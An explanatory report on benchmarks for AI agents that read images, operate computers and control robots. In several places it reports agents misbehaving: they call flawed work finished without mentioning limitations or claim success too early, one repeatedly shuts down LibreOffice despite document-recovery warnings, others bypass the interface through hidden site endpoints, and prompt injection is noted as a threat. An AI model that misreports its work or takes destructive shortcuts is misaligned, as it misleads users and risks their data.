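Lau, Udumulla and colleagues wrote 161 questions about images that life scientists interpret at work, such as gels, microscope pictures and plasmid maps, which are diagrams of circular DNA. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave these questions to current models with tools for running code and inspecting images. Each model answered every question three times and got credit for a question only if all three answers were right.

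In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Requiring three right answers lowered some models' scores a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi scored only 45%.

More inspection didn't reliably lead to better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Artificial Analysis also found that more capable models tended to use fewer tools. A model that interprets images less accurately may need to inspect them more often, so these results don't show that the tools were useless. Measuring how much inspection helps would require running the same model with and without the tools.

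The models worked differently on a question about the approximate molecular weight of a faint protein spot, marked 22, in a gel image only about 400 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, looked once more and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Over 18 turns, Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the gel's scale, increased the contrast and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons for the spot. It also calculated 53 for the printed label "22" beside the spot.

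Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, with grids and reference lines drawn over them, then answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured from the label and its arrow instead of the spot, and none of its later checks corrected the mistake.

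## On a computer screen, is it better to read the page's code or to look?

Unlike a camera image, a web page is drawn from code that describes what it shows, so an agent can read the code, look at the rendered page, or do both. In early tests, agents often did better with text because they tended to click in the wrong place when working from a picture. The best models now rarely make that mistake in ordinary office software, where the main advantage of code is that it costs less.

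### One form in three formats

Suppose an office has a web form for ordering paper, with a box for the quantity, a chart of past orders, a trash can icon and a Save button. A shortened version of its HTML might look like this:

```
<label for="q">Paper needed</label>
<input id="q" type="number" max="500" value="120">
<canvas id="history"></canvas>
<button class="ic-7"></button>
<button aria-label="Print">Save</button>
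<button class="offscreen">Approve</button>
```

From this code the browser builds an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements for the screen readers that blind people use. The tree drops the styling and keeps each element's role, name and state:

```
number box   "Paper needed"   value 120, maximum 500
canvas       (no name)
button       (no name)
button       "Print"
button       "Approve"
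```

The screenshot shows a box containing 120, a bar chart, a trash can and a button that says Save.

Both text versions make the quantity easy to fill in because they connect the words "Paper needed" to the right box and give the limit of 500, which isn't visible in the screenshot. The harness can also type into the box without aiming at a point on the screen.

But a program draws the chart on a canvas, and the page's code contains only the empty canvas, so an agent reading text can't find out that orders doubled in June. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Microsoft Office for the web also draws much of its interface on a canvas, and an agent can't get a spreadsheet's cells from the page source.

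The trash can has no name in either text version. A text-only agent could learn what it does by pressing it, but that might delete the order. When the code describes a page's contents, text can be enough. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, found that agents could pass an online survey's attention checks, which are meant to catch careless respondents, just by parsing the page's code.

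The Save button has the wrong screen-reader label, probably because someone copied a Print button to make it and forgot to change the label. The accessibility tree uses that label as the button's name, so an agent that reads only the tree would conclude that the form has no Save button.

The Approve button has the opposite problem, because it is in the code but outside the visible page. An agent reading text might press a button that no user can see. The screenshot also omits information, such as the choices in a closed menu and everything below the bottom of the window. Instructions placed on a page or in an image can also misdirect an agent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the threats that safety tests already target.

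The form takes roughly 100 tokens as HTML and fewer as an accessibility tree, while a 1920×1080 screenshot can take about 2,650. On busier screens, text can take more tokens than a screenshot, whose token count doesn't depend on how much is on the screen. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reports that accessibility trees for a set of desktop tasks averaged 8,758 tokens, ranging from 820 for basic operating-system tasks to 30,181 for spreadsheets. Full HTML is usually longer still because it includes scripts and styling.

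### From "click Save" to a point on the screen

An agent that reads text can name an element and let the harness click it, but an agent that works only from a screenshot has to find the element in the image and output its coordinates, such as `click(941, 579)`.

If the model received a shrunken picture, the harness has to convert the position back:

x_screen = x_model · W_screen / W_model

Here W is the width of each picture, and the same rule applies to heights. If the service reduced a 1920×1080 screen to 1280×720, the harness multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 and clicks at about (1412, 869).

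Suppose the button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high. A click anywhere inside it works, so a model aiming for the center can be off by 40 pixels to either side but only 15 up or down. Those 15 pixels are 10 in the shrunken picture. Spreadsheet cells and menu arrows are often smaller than this button.

Some models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, which puts this button at about (735, 804). A harness that treated those numbers as pixels would click 677 pixels too far left, even though the model had located the button correctly.

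With numbered marks, also known as Set-of-Marks, the model doesn't have to output coordinates. The harness finds the clickable elements with the accessibility tree or a detector, then draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The model outputs "click 14", and the harness looks up the center of box 14. Chat-Scene's object identifiers work similarly. According to the web page for XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a widely used desktop benchmark, such marks improve spatial reasoning. But an element that the tree or detector misses gets no number, and on a crowded page the boxes may cover text the agent needs to read.

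### What the first benchmarks found

WebArena (2023) tested agents on working copies of ordinary websites, including a shop and a forum. VisualWebArena (2024) added tasks that depend on pictures, and OSWorld (2024) moved to complete desktops. These are the success rates of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Text | Text with image captions | Screenshot | Screenshot and text | Numbered marks | People |
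|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14 | – | – | – | – | 78 |
| VisualWebArena | 7 | 13 | – | 15 | 16 | 89 |
| OSWorld | 12 | – | 5 | 12 | 12 | 72 |

On VisualWebArena, adding images doubled the score, though captions alone provided most of the gain. On OSWorld, the screenshot alone did worst, and adding it to the accessibility tree made no difference. A likely reason is that OSWorld's tree gives the position of every element, while a model with only a screenshot has to work out where to click. The model wasn't quite the same in each column, because GPT-4 handled the text and GPT-4V the images.

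### One model with text or screenshots

Takeshita and colleagues compared the inputs more strictly by using one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 OSWorld tasks. The agent had two attempts of up to 15 steps at each task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. It solved 7.0% of the tasks with screenshots and 15.6% with the accessibility tree. A cleaned-up tree raised the rate to 20.7% and used 22% as many tokens.

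The cleaning uses fixed rules that separate pop-ups from the page behind them, merge duplicate elements, cut long paragraphs and group elements by area of the screen. The rules also replace each element's corner and size with its center, so the model doesn't have to calculate where to click.

On a flight-booking page with a privacy pop-up, for example, the agent using screenshots recognized the pop-up but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps. With the ordinary tree, which lists the pop-up alongside everything it covers, the agent tried to use elements behind the pop-up. With the cleaned-up tree, it found the pop-up's controls and changed the necessary settings.

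The 7.0% probably understates what the model can do from a picture. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* lists a Qwen3-VL model at 31.3% with the same limit of 15 steps, although that agent could also call tools. A mistake in converting coordinates could explain the flight example, where the model identified the right button but its click missed. Takeshita and colleagues didn't test the tree and the screenshot together, so their results don't show whether each input makes up for the other's gaps.

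Stronger models have much less to gain from text. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, without an accessibility tree or code. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%. The systems differ in more than their input, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of text, but even a perfect text description could add at most 14 points to Fable 5's score. In VISTA's game tests, GPT-5.6 Sol played about as well with text as with images.

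### The case that computer use is solved

Artificial Analysis tested current models on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The agents worked from screenshots, without document text, an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. A fixed program checked each saved file item by item and gave partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but couldn't find fair ones that separated the best models on browser use.

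Two tasks that required following a drawn line accounted for most of the points the leading models still lost. Line-following was also the weakest area on BabyVision. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks.

The remaining mistakes are hard for a user to catch. Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Trying again often doesn't help, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong every time.

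### The case that it isn't

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argued the opposite, citing a best completion rate of only 20.6% on a newer benchmark, OSWorld 2.0. Steelman Labs is developing its own agent, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested agents that receive screenshots on 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report while new emails change what it has to do. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit, at about $72 per task. In the paper's analysis by task length, no model completed any task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes.

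Scores rose during the autumn. In early December, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a research partner in the project, ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67%. But it also lists Opus 5 at 31.43% with the same settings. Steel.dev, which tracks these results, says the lower figure comes from Snorkel AI's own run and warns that the August version of the benchmark changed the tasks and grading.

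The developers' own scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that run offline. The best completion rate is therefore between 31% and 44%, clearly higher than in June but far below 98%.

Part of the difference between 98% and 44% comes from the scoring. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 98% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 58% of such tasks (0.98²⁷). The office tasks give partial credit, so it is fairer to compare 98% with 78%.

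The rest of the gap is real. Opus 5 earned 44.33 points of its partial score from tasks it completed and 33.34 points from the other 55.67% of tasks. On average, it therefore earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. One misread digit per task would not lower the score that much.

Yuan and colleagues found that the agents they tested were mostly good at individual actions but lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

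Some failures did involve seeing and acting. On a hotel website, the agent correctly located the close button of a moving pop-up in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. An agent that takes five seconds to click would miss a button moving at 20 pixels a second by 100 pixels. A faster agent might avoid this problem, but a better encoder wouldn't help.

### Agents that go around the interface

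Steelman Labs argues chiefly that agents avoid the visible interface because they can't operate it as well as people do. To book a hotel suite in one task, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found the address that accepts reservations and sent the booking there directly. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in about a third of 216 runs.

Artificial Analysis' December results suggest that agents can click. An agent may choose code because one command replaces dozens of clicks. Steelman Labs' argument is stronger for interfaces that need quick reactions. It cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that people complete more than 95% of the time and models far less often.

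Bypassing the interface can also cause harm. In one run, after an unexpected prompt appeared, an agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents. A person who asked for help with a document would probably want the agent to stop and ask.

A script can also score high on a fixed test without looking at the screen. In a talk, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro (2026) described saving one successful series of actions for each task and replaying it. On a benchmark that never changes, this script can beat the model that produced the actions. Benchmark designers can defeat this extreme blind baseline by varying the starting conditions.

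Even on short tasks, more detailed testing showed more room for improvement. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and wrong clicks were still among the common failures of the models tested.

On this evidence, computer use is only partly solved. The best models can operate ordinary office software from screenshots, but they still fail at most tasks that take a person an hour or more.

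### Successes marked as failures

Some recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks, including WebArena, VisualWebArena and OSWorld, had marked as failures. Two language models judged each run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

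They concluded that 23 of the marks, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded but the checking program rejected the result. For example, an agent on WebArena correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but was marked as failing. In the other seven cases, the task was impossible. One required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

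These errors can noticeably change a score. Suppose a benchmark reports 60 successes and 40 failures. At the same error rates, about four of the failures would really be successes and two would be impossible tasks, so the true success rate would be about 65%. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, and benchmarks may also pass runs that should have failed, which would lower the true rate.

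The language models that judged the runs also depended on images. With the screenshots, one of them found 14 successes that had been marked as failures, but without them it found only 8. For the other, the number dropped from 10 to 6.

### How much would better vision help?

Dong and colleagues then classified the 122 true failures by the earliest mistake that made each run fail. Failures to check results or respond to feedback accounted for 39.3%, planning errors for 35.2%, and execution and grounding errors for only 13.9%. The rest were unclear or didn't fit these groups.

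Only 9 of the 122 failures (7.4%) came from choosing the wrong place or control on the screen. Taken literally, this means perfect clicking would have prevented the decisive mistake in just those nine.

That probably understates the value of better vision. The most common failure, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". It may have failed to see that nothing had changed, or seen this and carried on anyway. If all 36 cases were failures of vision, the share would rise from 7.4% to 37%. The true figure is likely in between, and the categories are uncertain because the two language models agreed only moderately on causes.

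Even without better vision, a harness can help prevent repeated actions by comparing the screenshots before and after a click and alerting the model when they are identical. The comparison needs no extra model call, but the harness would have to wait for slow pages to load to avoid false alarms.

Vision seems to matter more for current models on short tasks. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, the models rarely failed at planning or clicking, so misreading caused most of the remaining failures. Dong and colleagues reviewed older runs, and 93 of the 150 came from a collection published in 2025. A developer whose agent fills in spreadsheets should therefore improve how accurately it reads the screen. For an agent that handles hour-long jobs across several programs, better memory and checking would probably help more.

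### Scripts and declared tools

An agent can also write a program that operates a page. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues), a project from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, gives a model a terminal instead of a browser window. The model writes code that opens the browser, finds elements, fills in forms and waits for pages to load. A few lines of this code can replace a long series of clicks. The model can also take a screenshot when it needs one.

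On Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% this way and 33.5% without Webwright. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the harness. For example, the agent has to run its final script in a fresh folder and judge the result from logs and screenshots before it can finish. Lu and colleagues added this rule because the model often reported success too early.

Across 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% at an average cost of $2.37 per task, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 84.7% at an average of $6.09, both at April 2026 prices. The result is a script that other agents can reuse. If a script that cost $2.37 runs 100 times, creating it adds about 2.4 cents to each run. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could complete tasks by choosing from a collection of finished scripts.

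When a website changes, though, an old script may stop working or, worse, produce a wrong result without an error message. Somebody has to test scripts before reuse and replace the broken ones.

Artificial Analysis found a similar saving when it let models edit office files with code instead of using the browser. GPT-6.1 Terra's cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from $2.90 to $0.94. The top models also scored 2 to 3 points higher. On longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files, code cut Terra's cost by about 80%.

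With declared tools, the developer of a website or program publishes a list of functions that an agent can call, such as `order_paper(quantity)`. The agent doesn't have to find a button or write a script, but it can do only what those functions allow. The OSWorld-MCP leaderboard covers agents that have both these tools and the ordinary interface and must decide which to use.

Lu and colleagues expect agents to combine these methods, using tested scripts for familiar steps and clicks on sites that are new, unstable or can't be operated through code. On the paper form, a script could enter the quantity with one line of code, but the agent would still need a screenshot to see that the unlabeled button shows a trash can.

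## How reliable are agents that see and act in the physical world?

On real robot arms, the best general multimodal models now do about as well as models trained specifically for robots, but neither kind reliably completes varied tasks in ordinary places. Unlike most computer programs, a robot has no undo command for mistakes such as dropping a cup, and its surroundings keep changing while its model computes the next action.

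### Two ways to fetch a cup

Suppose someone asks a home robot to fetch the red cup from the kitchen. In one design, a language model plans the job and calls skills such as `go_to(kitchen)`, `find(red cup)` and `grasp(red cup)`. Each skill is a program or a small trained network that controls the motors. The language model needs to make a decision only when a skill ends, which may be every few seconds or less often. While `grasp` is running, the language model cannot affect the gripper.

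The other design uses a vision-language-action model, a multimodal model trained on recorded robot movements. It takes in camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements directly. To grasp a cup, it keeps outputting small movements until the cup is in the gripper, rather than calling a skill named "grasp".

Some of these models output movements as tokens. For example, a designer can divide a joint's 180-degree range into 256 steps and give each step a token. One step is then 0.7 degrees, which moves the end of a 60-centimeter arm by about 7 millimeters. Others generate a continuous trajectory (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-Plus*), so they don't have to round positions this way.

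Either way, the model usually predicts several movements from one set of images. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that carry out between 7 and 50 movements before taking in new images, which takes 0.35 to 2.5 seconds at 20 movements a second. If someone nudges the cup just after the model with the longest gap takes in images, the gripper may keep moving toward the cup's old position for 2.5 seconds.

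Figure and Google DeepMind combine a language model for planning with a vision-language-action model for movement, according to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). Figure's planner has only 7 billion parameters, which keeps delays short.

### From SayCan to 2026

Google's SayCan (2022) is an early example of the planning design. As Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, describe it, SayCan chooses a skill using both the language model's prediction and an estimate of whether the skill will succeed. It multiplies the two:

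score = P(skill is a useful next step) × P(skill succeeds from here)

If the robot is in the living room, the language model might give "pick up the cup" 0.6 and "go to the kitchen" 0.3. The chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9, since no cup is in reach. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first. SayCan's language model read only text, so the camera affected the plan only through the chances of success.

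In 2023, Google introduced PaLM-E, which put image vectors into the language model's input. Its plans could then depend on details in the image, but separate skills still carried them out. Later that year, Google DeepMind's RT-2 output the robot's movements as tokens, making it one of the first vision-language-action models.

Nguyen and colleagues documented a 2026 system that lets general models control a robot arm. The model (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7) receives pictures from two or three cameras, the joint positions as labeled numbers, and the instruction. It must reply with one function call, which can be `done`, `give_up`, or `move` with a target position for every joint. Software checks the target against safety limits and moves the arm there smoothly, and then the model gets new pictures. It can make at most 30 calls per attempt. The models had no extra training for this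 and no example movements to copy.

### Planning on a real robot

In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues tested only planning, using a wheeled robot that had no arms but could already map rooms and avoid obstacles. The language models called functions to drive, turn, take a photo, view the map or send a message. The six tasks all related to delivering butter in an office, and each model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same functions.

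Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models with 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%, while people averaged 95%. Gemini's score comes from 12 successes in 30 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. That is too wide to rank the models with confidence, but people clearly did better than all three. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

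Many failures had little to do with recognizing objects. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking it. When the researchers limited each move to 4 meters, models chose points in a straight line toward the goal, even through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 completed this task three times out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck because its failed moves carried the robot around the corner.

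Seeing and moving also affected each other. When asked which of three packages probably held butter, Claude suspected the right one but turned too far while trying to get a better view, lost sight of the packages and gave up. In other trials, a model drove toward some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training for robots, scored 27%. It had only four fewer successes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which doesn't show that the training did harm. But there is also little sign that this training helps a model understand a building's layout, since a later version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, did no better than the random baseline when Andon Labs had it draw floor plans from photographs.

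### A drone that took a wall for a doorway

In Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs developed in consultation with Anthropic, models write the software for a drone that finds and follows a person in an office, rather than flying the drone one command at a time. In a LessWrong discussion, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a reply that appears to be from the developers explains that models were very bad at flying it that way and that the drone was too slow to follow anyone.

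The job has five parts: building a 3D model of the office from video, locating the drone in it, flying between rooms, finding the person from a photo of their face, and following them. In simulation, Andon Labs compared each model's software with baseline programs that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, reached the baseline on four parts in at least one of ten runs, but on average it did so on only three. By mid-2026, the best score for building the 3D model was about 47% of the baseline.

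Fable 5's software then flew a real drone. It detected and followed a person better than the baseline software did, but it couldn't fly the drone from room to room. Errors in its 3D model led to errors in locating the drone, which flew into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic describes this as a demonstration and doesn't give the number of flights, so the success rate is unknown.

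Newer models may be better at building the 3D model. Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 50% higher than Fable 5 on Andon Labs' floor-plan test. But a drone needs correct distances, and a floor plan can get them wrong even when it connects the right rooms.

### Real robots at 124 sites

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger test between September 17 and October 28, 2026. Evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks with the objects they had. They then ran two models one after the other from the same starting setup, without knowing which models they were. They made 5,699 of these comparisons. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes an earlier project with a similar method, which made just over 600 comparisons across seven institutions with one type of robot.

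No model had been trained on the specific tasks, and none completed more than 13% of the tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, or handling cloth. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated easiest (1 to 4 out of 10) to 0.4% on the hardest (9 or 10). The overall rates are low partly because evaluators chose many hard tasks. The evaluation had no human baseline for how many tasks a person could complete by remote control.

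General models got further than the vision-language-action models in 394 of 901 direct comparisons, got less far in 265, and tied in the rest. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12.1 points of progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

This is impressive for models with no robot training, but the rules suited them. Each attempt had a limit on the number of movements, and a general model could take up to two minutes to choose the next one. That delay doesn't matter when a robot is picking up a cup from a table, but it would probably be too long for a person waiting to be handed the cup.

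MolmoAct2 did best of the five vision-language-action models in all six categories, but some of the researchers had developed it. Datasets from the MolmoAct2 project were also used to prepare the competing models for two of the robots. The evaluators didn't know which model was running, so deliberate favoritism is unlikely, but the choice of data could still have helped MolmoAct2.

In a second test, each vision-language-action model trained on 100 demonstrations of a task and then tried it 25 times. There were five tasks per robot. These are the average success rates in percent:

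| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82.4 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Franka, a research arm | 42.4 | 84.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 20.0 | 93.6 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| G1, a walking humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Practice made a large difference on the three fixed-arm robots, although their tasks were also different and probably easier. The researchers recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the high scores apply to a workplace that stays much the same. Even 25 successes in 25 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of about 87%. Evaluators also stopped two models early on one task each because the models were unsafe, and counted the remaining attempts as failures.

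The models failed at different points. When closing a laptop, G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 attempts, but got it halfway down only once. MolmoAct2 nearly closed it 24 times but fully closed it only 7 times. G0.5 may need to learn a longer push, while MolmoAct2 may not detect the last small gap or may not press hard enough.

Scores in developers' own reports vary widely with the test. *LM-X* (2026) reports 73.5% for its own model over seven real-robot tasks with 20 attempts each, but under 40% for π0.5 after training on the same data. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6% for its own model and 12.7% for π0.5 on 11 tasks from a public real-robot benchmark, whereas π0.5 scored 93.6% on a different robot and tasks in the test described above. The differences in robot and tasks probably explain more of this gap than the developers' interest in beating π0.5.

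### Moving the camera

Changing one thing at a time is hard in a real room, so most tests of this kind use simulation. Fei and colleagues started with LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models score above 90%. They then changed the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the wording, the lighting or the arrangement of objects. The table adds a newer model from *ΔWAM* (2026). All figures are percentage success rates in simulation.

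| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0, continuous movements | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast, movement tokens | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

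Moving the camera lowers performance so much because it changes how positions in the image correspond to arm movements. A cup appears in a different part of the image, but the arm still has to reach to the same place. New lighting changes the colors but not this correspondence. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's score dropped only 1.6 points when the lighting changed but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

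Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest doubled the camera's distance or moved it tens of degrees around the scene. An installer could avoid changes that large by fixing the camera to the robot.

Ide and colleagues found a flaw in LIBERO-Plus, which adds stray text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 85% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the scores of two small models by up to 51.7 points. Much of their apparent weakness therefore came from the text. The scores of eight other models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, changed by at most 8.2 points, which is too little to explain the camera results.

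Training on varied scenes makes agents more reliable. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied examples, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting position for the arm. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a method that describes movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed coordinates, which scored 69.7% with a moved camera.

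Handling rearranged objects is a separate problem from handling a moved camera. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives its model a structured demonstration of the task to follow. This raised its score by 23.5 points over a comparable model when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the objects moved, because the demonstration described the old arrangement.

### Signs of a memorized scene

A fall in the score shows that a model is fragile, and the model's movements can show why. In *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models that had scored above 90% in simulation dropped to almost nothing when objects were in new places, although the best result was 38%, for π0.5 on one set of tasks.

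When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the model was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed on nothing. This is strong evidence of memorization, because the spot was empty and the model can't have mistaken another object for the bottle. When they put a can of soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup.

The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". That result alone is weaker evidence, because if every training example from a scene has the same task, the model can learn what to do from the picture without using the words. Fei and colleagues got stronger evidence by asking for a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

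However, success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, so these models aren't simply replaying recordings. They may use the images to recognize the scene and choose which movement to repeat, without locating the object exactly. Black images are also unlike anything in training, so they could disrupt a model that uses its cameras properly.

The standard LIBERO test can't detect this memorization. Ide and colleagues found that in 6 of its 10 object-picking tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting setups. When they moved the target by 4 to 12 centimeters, keeping only positions where another model usually succeeded, X-VLA's simulated score fell from 97.8% to 22.1%. π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%, so memorization isn't inevitable in this design.

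Further training on a task can also make an agent less reliable outside the standard setups. After extra training on one task, π0.5 still scored 100% on the standard setups, but its score at the other positions tested fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

Observing the scene more often sometimes improves performance. The π0.5 scores of 98.2% and 89.5% are for a version that carried out 10 movements between observations. With its default of 50, it scored 85.7% and 40.2%. More frequent observation did not improve X-VLA's performance at the new positions, and in a different simulator, every model did worst at its shortest interval between observations.

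### Why 98% per step isn't enough

Fetching a cup might take 20 steps, counting each turn, door and grasp. As with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, a small failure rate per step adds up. If n independent steps each succeed with probability p, the chance of completing them all is

P = pⁿ

If a robot has a 98% chance of success at each step, independent of the other steps, it will complete 67% of 20-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need a 99.7% chance of success at each step.

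However, failures often share a cause. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps in a bright home and 96.1% in a dim one. The average is still 98%, but the robot completes 98% of its 20-step tasks in the bright home and 45% in the dim one. Its overall completion rate is 72%, slightly better than the 67% expected if every step had an independent 98% chance of success, but in the dim home it fails more often than it succeeds. Retrying there doesn't fix the poor lighting that causes the failures.

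Problems can also make each other worse. In simulation, Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes, such as a moved camera and new lighting, lowered success more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Errors can carry over from one step to the next, as they did with the drone, and a test that starts every step from a perfect position does not measure this.

Recovery works in the other direction. If the robot notices and fixes a share r of its failed steps, the formula becomes

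P = (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

Fixing half of the failures raises the result from 67% to 82%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 96%. But the robot can only fix failures that it perceives and that can be undone, such as an empty gripper but not a broken cup. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) introduces a real-robot test that scores recovery separately, which would help developers estimate r.

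Partial credit can hide these effects. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a real robot scored 86.6% on cleaning a table, a task with three steps each worth a third of the credit. Over ten attempts, that is about 26 of 30 steps. The robot finished the whole job in six attempts if the four missed steps were spread over four attempts, or in eight if they fell in only two.

### When a sensor fails

A depth camera can add a second estimate of how far away the cup is. A touch sensor can detect whether the gripper is holding anything, which helps when the gripper hides the cup from the camera. A simple way to combine two distance estimates, x₁ and x₂, is to weight each by the inverse square of its typical error σ:

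x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the color camera gives 50 centimeters with a typical error of 4, and the depth camera gives 46 with a typical error of 1. The formula gives 46.2 centimeters, close to the more accurate sensor's reading. But if the cup is made of clear glass, the depth camera may measure the wall behind it and give 60. The formula then gives 59.4, because it still weights the depth reading as if its typical error were 1, and the gripper knocks the cup over. With three or more estimates, the robot could use the median instead, as the campus robot did.

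A vision-language-action model learns from examples how to combine its inputs, so its response to a failed sensor depends on its training. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera in simulation but left the wrist camera working, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. A second camera is therefore a useful backup, but a robot that had been succeeding more than 90% of the time would now fail often. It would be safer for the harness to detect the black image and stop the arm.

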